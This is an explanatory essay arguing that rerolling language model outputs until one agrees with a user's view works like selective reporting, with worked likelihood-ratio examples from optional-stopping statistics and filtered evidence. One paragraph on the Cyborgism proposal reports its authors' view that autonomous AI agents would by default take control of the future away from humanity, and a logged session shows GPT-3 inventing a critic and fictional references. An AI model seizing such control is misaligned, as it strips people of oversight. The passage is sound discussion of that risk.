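# Rerolling Language Model Outputs as Optional Stopping and the Garden of Forking Paths

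## What rerolling is and what it is accused of

Rerolling means discarding a passage from a language model and generating another from the same prompt. Most chat applications have a button for it. People reroll emails and short stories, and some also reroll while they think. They ask a model to put a half-formed idea into words and keep generating until one version feels right.

Rerolling resembles some well-known faults in handling scientific data. In optional stopping, a researcher looks at the data so far and then decides whether to collect more. In p-hacking, a researcher tries different analyses or samples until one gives a statistically significant result, then reports that result. In the garden of forking paths, the analyst runs only one analysis but would have made different choices if the data had been different. If rerolling works like these, a person can end up convinced that an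 impartial model has confirmed their view, when they kept rerolling until it produced that view.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate a passage, software picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This procedure is called sampling, and one output sampled for a given prompt is a draw. Suppose a prompt ends with the words "She left the meeting because it was", and the model assigns 50% to "late", 30% to "boring" and 20% to "over". About half of all draws will continue with "late". In draws that continue with "boring", the model runs on a different text, so the later probabilities change too. After a few sentences, two draws from the same prompt may have almost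 nothing in common.

The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "late" rises from 50% to about 66% and "over" drops from 20% to about 11%. At 2, they become about 42% and 26%, so unlikely continuations come up more often. At zero, the software takes the most probable token every time, and a reroll returns the same passage (or nearly so, since small numerical differences can occur).

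A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever document it is given. If the prompt is a question, the continuation may be an answer, but it may also be a forum user's complaint that the question has been asked before. Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT by training it further, often with people's ratings of its replies, so that it answers consistently and helpfully. The drawback for anyone who rerolls is that the replies tend to be more alike.

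### A hunch and seven draws

Suppose a sociologist suspects that people stay in amateur choirs because somebody notices when they are missing. She has no data yet. She types two sentences of background and has a language model continue them. The first continuation is about the pleasure of singing, and the second is about breathing and stress. The third is close to her idea but shifts to loneliness in old age. On the seventh try she gets a paragraph about an empty chair in the alto section, better phrased than anything in her notes, and she stops.

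She is the curator, the person who decides which draws to keep and which to discard. The seventh paragraph is the kept text. Her acceptance rule is whatever made her stop there. She never wrote it down, and she might describe it as "good prose" when it was closer to "what I already think". A week later, when the other six paragraphs are gone, she finds the seventh again, and it reads as though someone else had arrived at her idea independently.

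Real sessions are messier, as a documented one from 2022 shows. Thomas Basbøll steered a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 through writing a five-paragraph academic essay about sleep research. He published the steps in *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?* because the statistician Andrew Gelman had suggested that he show all the prompts and outputs. At one point Basbøll typed a sentence saying that scholars had seriously criticized a well-known sleep researcher. The next draw supplied a critic who appears not to exist, along with a paper in *Science* and a quotation. Later he asked for a list of references, which he would accept if it looked plausible. That took a few tries, with changes to the prompt between them, and most of the references on the list he accepted were fictional.

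Even this unusually open record leaves out most of what the model generated. Basbøll had set the "best of" option to 18, so the service generated eighteen candidates at a time and returned only the one with the highest probability under the model, regardless of his taste. The log omits the other seventeen, as well as the failed reference lists.

### Loom and cyborgism

Most applications show a single line of text and a cursor. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, describes text generation as a very wide tree of possible continuations, which the software normally hides from the user. The program Loom shows this tree. According to socketteer's *loom*, the program's public code page, users can go to any point in a text, generate a chosen number of continuations from there, and expand, edit, bookmark or delete the resulting branches. Loom saves the tree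 to a file, so branches the user passed over stay available unless deleted.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) includes interviews with people who worked on poems with a branching interface and with ChatGPT. One participant liked the branching version for covering "so many different lenses", and another found it good for coming up with ideas. Both comments are about the usefulness of variety, not about what a writer should conclude from the branch they choose.

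Janus, the researcher who made Loom, got the idea from AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was the only public way to use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. In an appendix to *Cyborgism* (2023), a proposal written with Nicholas Kees, Janus recalls that the game's first output was typically far worse than what came after enough presses of the retry button, at fifteen seconds a press. Janus built a tool that displayed up to a dozen draws side by side, and later built Loom. Janus generates a batch of draws, keeps one, continues from it, and chooses again, usually within a paragraph, a method Janus calls "manual iterative rejection sampling". The batch size is not fixed in advance and ranges from fewer than five draws on average to more than a hundred, depending on when a satisfactory one appears. Janus writes little by hand and reports being able to steer a text anywhere without typing a word.

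The proposal concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Kees and Janus expect that autonomous agents, systems that pursue goals with little human help, will by default take control of the future away from humanity. They fear that work on automated research assistants brings such agents closer. Their alternative is to leave base models as they are and train researchers to use them. In their account, a base model is a simulator, which predicts how a text will continue and has no preference about where the text ends up. The person supplies the preferences by choosing among branches. Cyborgism's central claim is therefore that in such a pairing "the human is the only one steering".

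The claim drew objections even from readers who liked the proposal. One commenter called it an important truth, but false when stated unconditionally, because some steering also happens within the text the model generates. The commenter's examples were the human values a model absorbs from its training text and simulated characters that seem to pursue goals. Another commenter thought the most basic problem was that nobody knows how to tell whether the person in such a pairing remains in control. Kees and Janus concede part of this, writing that researchers could end up building systems in which the human is not the source of agency, because nobody has yet formalized the relevant intuitions about agency.

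### The worry of 2020

The comparison with bad science is about as old as public access to GPT-3. In July 2020, the user skybrian published a short post titled *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* on the discussion forum LessWrong. The title alludes to the discovery that many published findings in psychology, medicine and other fields are false or badly inaccurate. In the overview *The Replication Crisis* (2013), Gwern blames systemic biases in science for a literature "filled with false positives and exaggerated effects".

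skybrian's concern was that people enjoying themselves with AI Dungeon were forgetting how easy it is to fool oneself. Undo and retry were always at hand and randomness was on by default, so a player could keep going until a good reply came. Keeping the whole distribution of replies would have been better science, skybrian remarked, but less fun. A player who never retried still had to decide whether to share the transcript. Interesting transcripts went out and boring failures did not, which is the "file drawer" bias familiar from research, where studies that find nothing stay unpublished. Readers then linked to and upvoted the most striking of the transcripts that did go out. Each step selects in the same direction, and a reader at the end of the chain has no way to work out how much selecting took place.

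One commenter responded by suggesting that people note where rerolls happen or at least how many there were, sample repeatedly around any impressive result and summarize what comes up, and include some runs in which the model fails. The commenter doubted that this would be enough, because learning that 30% of the replies were correct does not give a reader the same impression as reading the bad 70%, which no one wants to do. AI Dungeon also did not save discarded replies at the time. Its help page now describes a history from which players can restore entries they removed with undo or retry.

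Some people were already reporting their rerolls. TurnTrout, another LessWrong user, published a series of interviews with GPT-3 that summer in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, with the notice "Unless otherwise noted, I did not reroll the answer." A comment under that post shows why the notice matters. The commenter had prompted the model with a made-up logic lesson, in which all "blargs" are "schminky" but not all schminkies are blargs, and on the first try got a reply that seemed to show total understanding. Several rerolls of the same prompt then gave nonsense. The commenter concluded that GPT-3 was capable of sophisticated logic but took its role to be that of a dumb human. But the first reply only defines a blarg as a hairy man with a big nose and a schminky as an ugly person with no fashion sense. It doesn't state that every blarg is schminky; the commenter read that into the reply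 and then explained away the failures.

A commenter on skybrian's post argued that bad prompting creates a larger bias than selecting good replies. Selection can make good replies look universal when they are one in a hundred, but a poor prompt can turn a near-certain success into a one-in-a-billion event, and critics share bad replies even more eagerly than enthusiasts share good ones. At temperature zero, if the most probable tokens after a prompt lead to a wrong answer, the model will give that answer every time. Gwern (2020) stated the general principle, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence."

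This is largely right as a principle about capability. Someone who wants to know whether a model can solve a hard problem at all may reroll many times, and one correct solution shows that it can, provided that guessing could not have produced it. The sociologist, however, wants to know whether her idea about choirs is true, and a model that can state the idea well can usually state a rival idea well too. Finding a good statement of her idea in the tree shows only that the model could produce it. skybrian made a similar distinction in the comments, saying that generating and testing is legitimate if one does it consistently, but that only the alternate takes would show how good the generator is alone.

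### False positives and likelihood ratios

A false positive is a result that indicates an effect where there is none. If a test for an illness comes back positive for 5 of every 100 healthy people, those five results are false positives. Repeating the test on a healthy person until it comes back positive will eventually produce a false positive, and p-hacking does harm in much the same way.

A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an observation is if a claim is true as if it is false. Suppose a test comes back positive for 90 of every 100 people who are ill and 5 of every 100 who are healthy. A positive result is then 90/5, or 18, times as probable in an ill person as in a healthy one, which is fairly strong evidence of illness. When the ratio is 1, the observation is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's belief in the claim.

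Suppose that each draw has a one in ten chance of stating the sociologist's idea, whether or not the idea is true. Seven draws give her a 52% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.9⁷), and 22 draws give her a 90% chance. If she is willing to keep drawing indefinitely, she is certain to get it. Her observation, "I ended up with a paragraph that states my idea", then has a likelihood ratio of 1. She might have learned a little about the contents of the model's training text from the number of draws she needed, but she did not count them.

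### The accusation

The case against rerolling as a way of testing ideas comes down to this argument:

1. The model is an indifferent sampler. Once the curator has fixed the prompt, the draws do not depend on what the curator hopes to read.
2. The curator rerolls until a draw agrees with a view that the curator already holds, and then stops.
3. The curator forgets the discarded draws, or never mentions them.
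4. The curator, or a later reader, takes the kept text as support for the view.
5. So the acceptance rule, and not the model, decided which view survived, and the apparent support came from the curator.

The argument assumes, without saying so, that the draws differ. If 95 of 100 draws from the sociologist's prompt had mentioned the empty chair, her first draw would probably have mentioned it too, and her acceptance rule would have had almost no effect, because the prompt and the model's training would already have determined the result. The rule's influence is a matter of degree, and Janus treats it as a quantity, expressed in "bits of selection".

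Premises 1 and 2 also describe many people who are making no mistake. A novelist who rerolls a scene twenty times and keeps the best one wants her own taste to decide. The problem arises at premise 4, when someone treats the kept text as a reason to believe something. Janus's testimony covers both uses. Much of it concerns fiction, and Janus mostly deliberately exploits the model's tendency to make things up. But Janus also used the method to develop concepts for alignment research, and mentions a running joke in which a collaborator proposes an idea and Janus answers that GPT had already suggested it days or months before. Janus says this is basically true. It may well be, but Janus's largest tree of draws is about 10,000 pages long, and many ideas will have some earlier match in an archive of that size.

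Premise 1 is the most open to dispute, and cyborgism needs something close to it. A defender of the practice cannot have both complete control over the text and independent confirmation from it. If only the human steers, a kept text agrees with its curator's view because the curator made it agree, so it cannot serve as a second opinion. If the skeptical commenter is right and the model steers too, the text may carry some information that the curator did not put there, but then the human is not fully in charge.

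Indifference is also harder to maintain over a long session than in a single draw, because each kept paragraph becomes part of the prompt for the next one. After the sociologist has accepted one paragraph about the empty chair, further draws will tend to take the chair for granted, and by the third page she may hardly need to reroll. In *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent*, a LessWrong user who tested GPT-3 on ethical problems reports much the same main lesson, that the model's output depended a great deal on how the conversation had reached that point. The draws on page three are still indifferent to her hopes in the narrow sense of premise 1, but they continue a prompt that by then consists mostly of text she chose to keep.

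## Optional stopping in statistics and how rerolling differs from it

Optional stopping seems to be the scientific practice most similar to rerolling. In both, someone keeps checking the results and stops once they look good. But a researcher normally keeps the earlier participants in the data, while the sociologist discarded six paragraphs, and the discarding matters more than the stopping.

### Why extra looks produce false positives

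Researchers in psychology and many other fields rely on significance tests. They start with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and compute a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant. When there is no effect, a researcher who sets the number of participants in advance and tests once has a 5% chance of a false positive.

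Adding participants and testing again raises the chance of a false positive. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* (Szucs, 2016) illustrates this with 40 datasets in which there is no real effect. About two of the 40 are significant by chance. If the researcher adds one participant to every dataset and tests again, about two are again significant, but not necessarily the same two. A researcher who stops at the first significant result therefore accumulates false positives from every round.

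The false-positive rate keeps rising with the number of tests. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, reproduce the figures for a researcher who tests after each batch of data: 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 25% with twenty. With no limit on the number of tests, a false positive is certain. In a survey they cite, 58% of researchers admitted to having collected more data after checking whether the results were significant, and 22% to having stopped early because they had found what they were looking for. Some had respectable reasons, since stopping once the answer is clear saves money on expensive brain scans and medical trials.

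The best-known figures come from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which simulated 15,000 samples of random data with no effect for each scenario and counted how often a researcher would find one anyway. A researcher who tests 20 people per group and, if the result is not significant, adds 10 more per group and tests again has a false positive rate of 7.7%. One who starts with 10 per group and tests again after adding each participant per group, stopping at 50 per group if no result is significant, has a rate of 22.1%. Adding 20 per group between tests instead lowers that rate to 12.7%.

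They then combined the extra look with three other choices. The researcher could use either of two outcome measures or their average, control for gender or not, and drop one of three experimental conditions. Together the four choices produced a significant result 60.7% of the time. Only the extra look is optional stopping, and most of the increase comes from the other three, which are choices about what to analyze and report.

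To show that this also happens with real participants, Simmons and colleagues had undergraduates listen to songs. Those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, according to their dates of birth, almost a year and a half younger than those who heard a different song (p = 0.04). The researchers had checked the results after about every ten participants. They had also left a third song out of the analysis and adjusted for the age of the participants' fathers, one of many things they had asked about.

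### The Bayesian reply

Many statisticians think the problem with optional stopping lies in p-values, not in checking the data before deciding whether to stop. A Bayesian analyst sets odds on the competing hypotheses before seeing the data, then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio computed from the data. If a hypothesis doesn't specify some quantity, such as the size of an effect, the analyst averages the likelihood over the possible values, weighting each by its plausibility under a prior distribution. The resulting ratio is called a Bayes factor.

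A Bayes factor can be much less impressive than a p-value from the same data. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, imagines asking 1,000 coins to land tails and getting 527 tails. This result is significant at the 5% level, but it is only 4.3 times as probable if the request raises the chance of tails to 52.5% as it is if the request does nothing. A skeptic who started at a million to one against the request having an effect should still be at more than 200,000 to one against.

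The stopping rule does not affect the result of such a calculation. Suppose the sociologist interviews long-standing choir members. If her idea is right, 60% of them will say that somebody would notice their absence, and if it is wrong, 50% will. Each "yes" is then 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, times as probable if she is right as if she is wrong, and each "no" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, times as probable. After 20 yeses and 10 noes, the likelihood ratio is 1.2²⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 4.1. The ratio is the same whether she planned 30 interviews from the start or stopped at the 30th because she liked the total. Either way, her decision to stop depended only on the answers she had heard, so given those answers, she was equally likely to stop whether her idea is right or wrong. The probability of stopping therefore appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels.

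Rouder checked this by simulation. A virtual coin flip decided whether each experiment had no effect or an effect of a set size, and the computer then calculated the odds from ten observations. Among the experiments where the calculated odds were about 3.5 to 1 in favor of no effect, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6. Rouder then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. The calculated odds still matched the true proportions.

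In a further run he stopped each experiment as soon as its p-value fell below 0.05. The false positive rate of the significance test rose to 11.5%, while the Bayesian odds stayed accurate. These results are compatible because the two figures measure different things. The false positive rate is the share of experiments without an effect that end in a significant result. The odds describe how many of the experiments that ended with a given strength of evidence had a real effect. Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014) accepted in a reply that a Bayes factor keeps its meaning whatever the stopping rule. They added that stopping rules can still influence what data a researcher collects, and so which Bayes factors turn up.

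### When nobody quite believes the prior

When a hypothesis left the size of the effect open, Rouder's simulations drew the true size from the same prior distribution that the analysis assumed. Researchers seldom have a prior that they believe describes the true effect size in this way. They mostly use default priors, which are standard choices with good mathematical properties. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) found that Rouder's results are less reassuring about optional stopping when researchers use these priors.

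A popular default for comparing averages is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve that gives very large effects a fair amount of probability. For a crop that normally grows two meters tall, it can imply a more than one in twenty chance that a new fertilizer adds another six meters. So de Heide and Grünwald fixed the true effect at a plausible value, a rise in average height from 1 meter to 1.3, and repeated the simulation. The calculated odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and badly off with stopping at 10 to 1, where experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence.

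Other default priors depend on the design of the study. Suppose a researcher has planned 40 pots of wheat at various doses of fertilizer and looks at the results after 23. A common prior for this kind of analysis is different for 23 pots than for 40, and no rule determines which version the researcher should use to decide whether to stop. De Heide and Grünwald also asked several Bayesians who use a standard prior for coin tosses whether they would accept a bet that this prior makes favorable. Most declined the bet, which paid 11 cents if the coin almost always landed the same way and cost a dollar if it was nearly fair.

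This restricts Rouder's claim but doesn't refute it. Someone whose prior expresses their actual beliefs can stop collecting data whenever they like. Everyone else has to be careful, though a weaker guarantee still holds when the null hypothesis is fully specified, meaning that it has no unknown parameters.

### The one-in-twenty bound

That guarantee limits how often optional stopping can produce strong evidence for a false claim. Suppose a researcher keeps collecting data until the likelihood ratio in favor of a claim reaches 20. If both hypotheses are fully specified and the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher continues. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the general form, known as Ville's inequality, in which the chance of ever reaching a ratio of c is at most 1/c.

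The choir interviews show why. Suppose the sociologist starts with one euro and multiplies her money by 1.2 after each "yes" and by 0.8 after each "no", so that her money always equals the likelihood ratio. If her idea is wrong, yeses and noes are equally common, and the bets are fair because the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. If she stops when she reaches 20 euros, she finishes with an average of at least 20 euros times her chance of ever getting there. Fair bets cannot raise that average above the one euro she started with, so her chance is at most 5%. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) makes the same point by noting that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most 50%.

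If her idea is right, the bets favor her and her ratio is certain to reach 20 eventually, after about 150 interviews on average. Reaching 20 is evidence for her idea because the ratio would rarely get that high if the idea were false.

The bound fails if neither hypothesis is true. Sanborn and Hills consider a test between a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time, when the actual coin is fair. Every head multiplies the ratio by three and every tail divides it by three, so the ratio reaches 27 to 1 once there are three more heads than tails. A fair coin will eventually produce that lead, and it will eventually produce the opposite lead too. Rouder responds to examples of this kind by arguing that comparing two badly wrong hypotheses gives no useful information under any stopping rule. That seems right, but the researcher still has to find out that both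 are badly wrong.

The bound can also fail when the null hypothesis doesn't specify some quantity. According to the review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), Bayes factors then control the error rate under optional stopping only with special priors. Statisticians have developed e-values for this situation. An e-value is a measure of evidence that, like the fair bets above, averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A researcher who tracks one can check the results after every observation and still control the error rate.

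### Starting again

All of this applies to a single dataset that grows with each observation. The sociologist may stop her interviews when she likes, but every "no" she has heard stays in the product and lowers the ratio. Someone who rerolls discards the data collected so far and starts a new dataset.

Suppose each fresh start has a 1 in 20 chance of producing strong evidence for a false claim. The chance that at least one of twenty starts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Szucs gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ for k independent tests that each have an error rate of α. The 64% figure assumes that the chance per start equals the upper bound of 1 in 20, but *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) points out that the true chance can be appreciably smaller. At 4% per start, the chance of at least one success in twenty starts would be 56%. Either way, a person who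 may restart without limit is sure to succeed eventually, as with the sociologist's draws, so reaching 20 no longer separates a true claim from a false one.

| What the researcher does when the claim is false | Chance of reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|
| Keeps all data and continues as long as desired | At most 5% |
| Makes 20 fresh starts, each with a 5% chance, and reports the best | 64% |
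| Restarts without limit and reports the one that worked | 100% |

The 1 in 20 bound still applies if the sociologist counts her discarded interviews, because all the interviews together form one growing pile. Suppose she abandons a set of interviews whenever its ratio falls to one half and starts again with new singers. If her idea is wrong, each set has about a 1 in 39 chance of reaching 20 before it falls to one half. Eventually a set will reach 20, and on its own it will look like strong evidence. But each abandoned set halves the ratio for the interviews as a whole. With five abandoned sets, the whole record has a ratio of 20/32, or about 0.6, which counts slightly against her idea.

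Rerolling is therefore closer to selective reporting than to optional stopping, and the Bayesian defense does not cover it. Under that defense, the reasons for stopping are irrelevant once all the data are reported, but rerolling discards every draw except the one kept. If the sociologist had saved all seven draws and counted how many contained her idea, she could have stopped at the seventh for any reason and still used the count to estimate how often the model produces it.

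The closest statistical match to rerolling comes from Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*. Suppose a researcher measures one quantity after another until a measurement lands very close to 20, and then reports only that one. A routine Bayesian analysis of the report would wrongly conclude that the quantity is about 20, because its likelihood ignores the fact that this procedure only reports measurements close to 20, whatever the true value. With the correct likelihood, the report is almost equally probable for every possible true value, so the reader should believe what they believed before. Giordano compares this to censored data, where some values never reach the analyst.

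Giordano thinks the textbook defense of optional stopping encourages people to overlook this. Edwards, Lindman and Savage gave a classic statement of that defense in 1963, and it covers data collected until they meet a criterion that is sure to be met eventually. They mentioned an exception, in which lions chase a naturalist away from a watering hole before he can count how many of them drink there. They apologized for the facetious example and said they had been unable to think of a serious one, but a researcher who reports only the experiment that worked is a serious example.

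*Posterior-Hacking* (Simonsohn, 2014) simulated researchers who wanted either a p-value below 0.01 or a Bayes factor above 3, two standards that are about equally strict in practice. Adding ten participants per group after an unsuccessful first look raised the chance of a false positive from 1% to 1.7% under the p-value standard and to 1.8% under the Bayesian one. When the researcher could also choose among three outcome measures, drop a condition and drop outliers, the rates were 20.1% and 20.8%. The extra look alone did little harm in these simulations. The large increase came from adding choices that leave something out of the report, and a Bayes factor gives no more protection against those than a p-value does.

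Disclosure is the usual remedy for optional stopping, but it works less well for rerolling. Simmons and colleagues propose that authors choose a stopping rule before collecting data and report it along with every measure and condition. They concede that these requirements cannot reveal experiments that an author ran but never mentioned. A reroll is much more like an unmentioned experiment than an unmentioned measure, and it takes only a few seconds, while an experiment can take a semester.

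### Replacing only the weak parts

Many people who write with a model keep most of a passage and regenerate only the sentence they like least. Szucs simulated the statistical equivalent with samples of 16 participants and no real effect. Replacing a randomly chosen participant with a new one and testing again brought the overall false positive rate above 10% after four replacements and above 15% after nine. The rate rises even when the researcher has no preference about whom to remove, because each replacement allows another test on slightly different data.

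Replacing the participant who fits the hypothesis worst produces false positives far more effectively. After only two such replacements, almost 20% of the samples were significant on the latest test alone. Every new participant came at random from a population with no effect, so the bias came entirely from the choice of whom to remove. A curator who regenerates the least convincing sentence of a paragraph introduces bias in the same way, even if the sampling itself is unbiased.

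### Dropping a passage after a weak opening

Curators also abandon draws early. The sociologist might read the first sentence, see that it concerns breathing and stress, and reroll without reading on. This should make it easier for her to get the text she wants. In research, abandoning a study because the early data look unpromising can make it harder to get the desired result.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack noticed that the effects in Daryl Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception were larger among the earlier participants. He suspected that Bem had run many small pilot studies, dropped the disappointing ones and added participants to the rest. Joe, Leif and Uri (2018), who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, examined this idea on their blog, Data Colada. *Pilot-Dropping Backfires (So Daryl Bem Probably Did Not Do It)* measured how many participants a researcher needs, on average,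 to obtain one false positive. With 100 people in each of two groups and no questionable practices, one study in twenty produces a false positive by chance, so the researcher needs an average of 4,000 participants.

They then simulated a researcher who runs the first 25 people per group as a pilot and completes the study only if the pilot looks good. If the pilot has to reach a p-value below 0.05, a false positive takes about 50% more participants than it does without any tricks. If the threshold is 0.01, a false positive takes about 18,000 participants. The most efficient rule is lenient, dropping only pilots with p-values above roughly 0.30, and even that only reduces the number to about 3,400. Dropping a bad pilot saves the participants needed to finish a study that would probably have failed, but it also ends some studies that would have recovered. Under a strict rule, this loss is larger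 than the saving.

Dropping pilots increases the number of participants needed to produce each false positive, but it also makes false positives more common among completed studies, which are the ones people hear about. Under the 0.05 rule, each start uses 50 participants, and one in twenty continues with another 150, for an average of 57.5. At about 6,000 participants per false positive, the researcher starts roughly 104 studies and completes about five for each false positive. So around one completed study in five is a false positive, compared with one in twenty when nobody drops pilots.

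For text, even the protection that cost provides is doubtful. When a study tests an effect that doesn't exist, a good pilot doesn't predict the results of later participants. It helps the final result only because the pilot participants make up a quarter of the final sample. In a language model draw, however, the opening influences all the text that follows.

Suppose the sociologist's draws are ten sentences long and one in ten states her idea. If she reads every draw to the end, she reads 100 sentences for each usable paragraph. Now suppose she reads on only when the first sentence mentions somebody's absence, which happens in one draw out of five. If 40% of those draws go on to state her idea, she reads 35 sentences per usable paragraph. If only 12% do, she reads about 117, so the shortcut makes her read more, as it does in the simulations. The break-even point is 14%, and an opening sentence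 about an empty chair probably exceeds it. In any case, the time involved hardly restrains her when a new draw takes seconds.

Joe and colleagues contrast pilot dropping with pilot-hacking, in which the researcher tries different analyses on the pilot until it looks strong, then collects the remaining participants and analyzes them in the same or a very similar way. This would require far fewer participants, since one pilot can often replace twenty and the study begins with an inflated effect. They suspect that it also feels honest to the researcher. Janus's way of working with Loom is more like pilot-hacking than pilot dropping, since each chosen paragraph serves as a successful pilot for the next.

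## What a kept text is evidence of

In the earlier example, the draws were as likely to state the sociologist's idea if it was false as if it was true, so they provided no evidence that rerolling could destroy. Suppose instead that a draw agrees with her view 60% of the time if the view is true and 30% if it is false. This gap could arise if singers write more about empty chairs when empty chairs matter to them, and if some of that writing reached the model's training text. Suppose also, for now, that each draw is independent evidence.

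### How the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1

If she takes one draw and reports it whatever it contains, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3, or 2, and disagreement has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. A reader who gave the view a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 67% after agreement and lower it to 36% after disagreement.

Now suppose she rerolls until a draw agrees and shows only that draw. Let p be the chance that a single draw agrees. She stops at draw n if the first n − 1 draws disagree and the next one agrees, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p. These probabilities sum to 1 over all n for any p above zero, so she is certain to end up with an agreeing text whether her view is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1, and the reader's belief should not change. She needs 1.7 draws on average if her view is true and 3.3 if it is false, but the reader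 sees only one agreeing text in either case.

The evidence is still there in the number of draws. If she reports that draw n was the first to agree, the ratio is

(0.6/0.3) × (0.4/0.7)ⁿ⁻¹

| First agreeing draw | Likelihood ratio | Probability for a reader who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.14 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.21 | 18% |
| 7 | 0.07 | 7% |

The kept draw contributes a factor of 2 and each discarded draw a factor of 0.57, so two discarded draws outweigh the one she kept. A reader who learns that she needed five draws should find her view less likely than before, even though the only text they see supports it.

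When she hides the count, the counts that would favor the view and those that would weigh against it cancel exactly. If the view is false, she stops at the first draw 30% of the time, at the second 21% and at the third 15%. The ratios in the table, weighted by these probabilities and continued over all possible counts, average 1.

Nobody rerolls forever, of course. Suppose she gives up after m tries and shows a text only if she found one that agrees. The ratio is then

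(1 − 0.4ᵐ) / (1 − 0.7ᵐ)

The ratio is 1.65 with a limit of two tries, 1.19 with five, and 1.01 with twelve, which is about as many draws as Janus's early tool displayed side by side. A curator willing to try a dozen times therefore removes nearly all the evidence a kept text could provide. Most of the evidence the reader misses is in the failed attempts. Five disagreeing draws in a row would be strong evidence against the view, with a ratio of 0.06, but a curator who gives up usually has no text to show and doesn't mention the attempt.

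She may also be less strict. Suppose she keeps every draw that agrees and a quarter of those that disagree, perhaps because she likes the prose. If k is the fraction of disagreeing draws she keeps, her kept text agrees with probability

p / (p + k(1 − p))

That is 86% if the view is true and 63% if it is false, for a ratio of 1.36. A disagreeing text from this curator has a ratio of 0.39, so it is stronger evidence against the view than an unselected disagreeing draw, which has a ratio of 0.57. If her view were true, she would probably have found an agreeing draw before settling for this one.

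### Evidence and the procedure that selected it

These calculations illustrate a general problem with filtered evidence, which LessWrong's *Filtered evidence* defines as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased two-thirds toward heads or two-thirds toward tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin favors heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

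The same true report can favor heads or tails, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Each head is twice as probable if the coin favors heads, and each tail is half as probable. If the speaker picked those three flips before tossing the coin, the report favors heads by 8 to 1. If the speaker always lists every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the report favors tails by 16 to 1. If the speaker wants people to believe the coin favors heads, and names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the report favors heads by only about 1.4 to 1, because a coin that favors tails still lands heads at least three times in 70% of ten-flip runs.

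The listener should therefore ask how likely this speaker, following this procedure, was to say this sentence. As *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* puts it, "The spoken sentence is not the fact itself". For a kept text, the fact is that a model generated a certain paragraph, while the reader observes that a curator chose to show it.

Statisticians had met the problem long before in the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host opens another door, which turns out to be empty, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching wins two times in three. If the host would have opened that door whatever was behind it, switching wins half the time. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses. Steve Selvin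 published the puzzle in 1975, and according to IMA's *Don’t Switch! Why Mathematicians’ Answer to the Monty Hall Problem is Wrong*, his second letter that year credited a correspondent with pointing out that the solution depends on critical assumptions about the host's behavior.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, describe the usual mistake as calculating in a "naive space", a list of possibilities that includes the facts but leaves out the procedure for reporting them. They credit this diagnosis to Shafer (1985) and to Halpern and Tuttle (1993). A person can safely ignore the procedure under a condition called coarsening at random, which requires that every possibility compatible with a report was equally likely to lead to that report. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition holds rather infrequently.

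*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which the naive calculation fails even though nobody intends to mislead. Someone rolls a die and tells you either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the result is 3 or 4, both statements are true, and the speaker chooses between them at random. You hear the first statement. The naive calculation gives a probability of one half that the result is 3 or 4. But a 1 or a 2 always leads to this statement, while a 3 or a 4 leads to it only half the time, so the correct probability is one third.

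The same work proposes ways to update when the selection procedure is unknown, as is normal for someone reading a kept text. A rough version needs only a guess about how curators behave. Suppose half of them show their first draw whatever it contains, and half reroll without limit until a draw agrees with their view. An agreeing text then turns up with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 if the view is true and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 if it is false, a ratio of 1.23. If only one curator in ten rerolls, the ratio is 1.73. An honest curator's text is weaker evidence because readers cannot tell it from the others.

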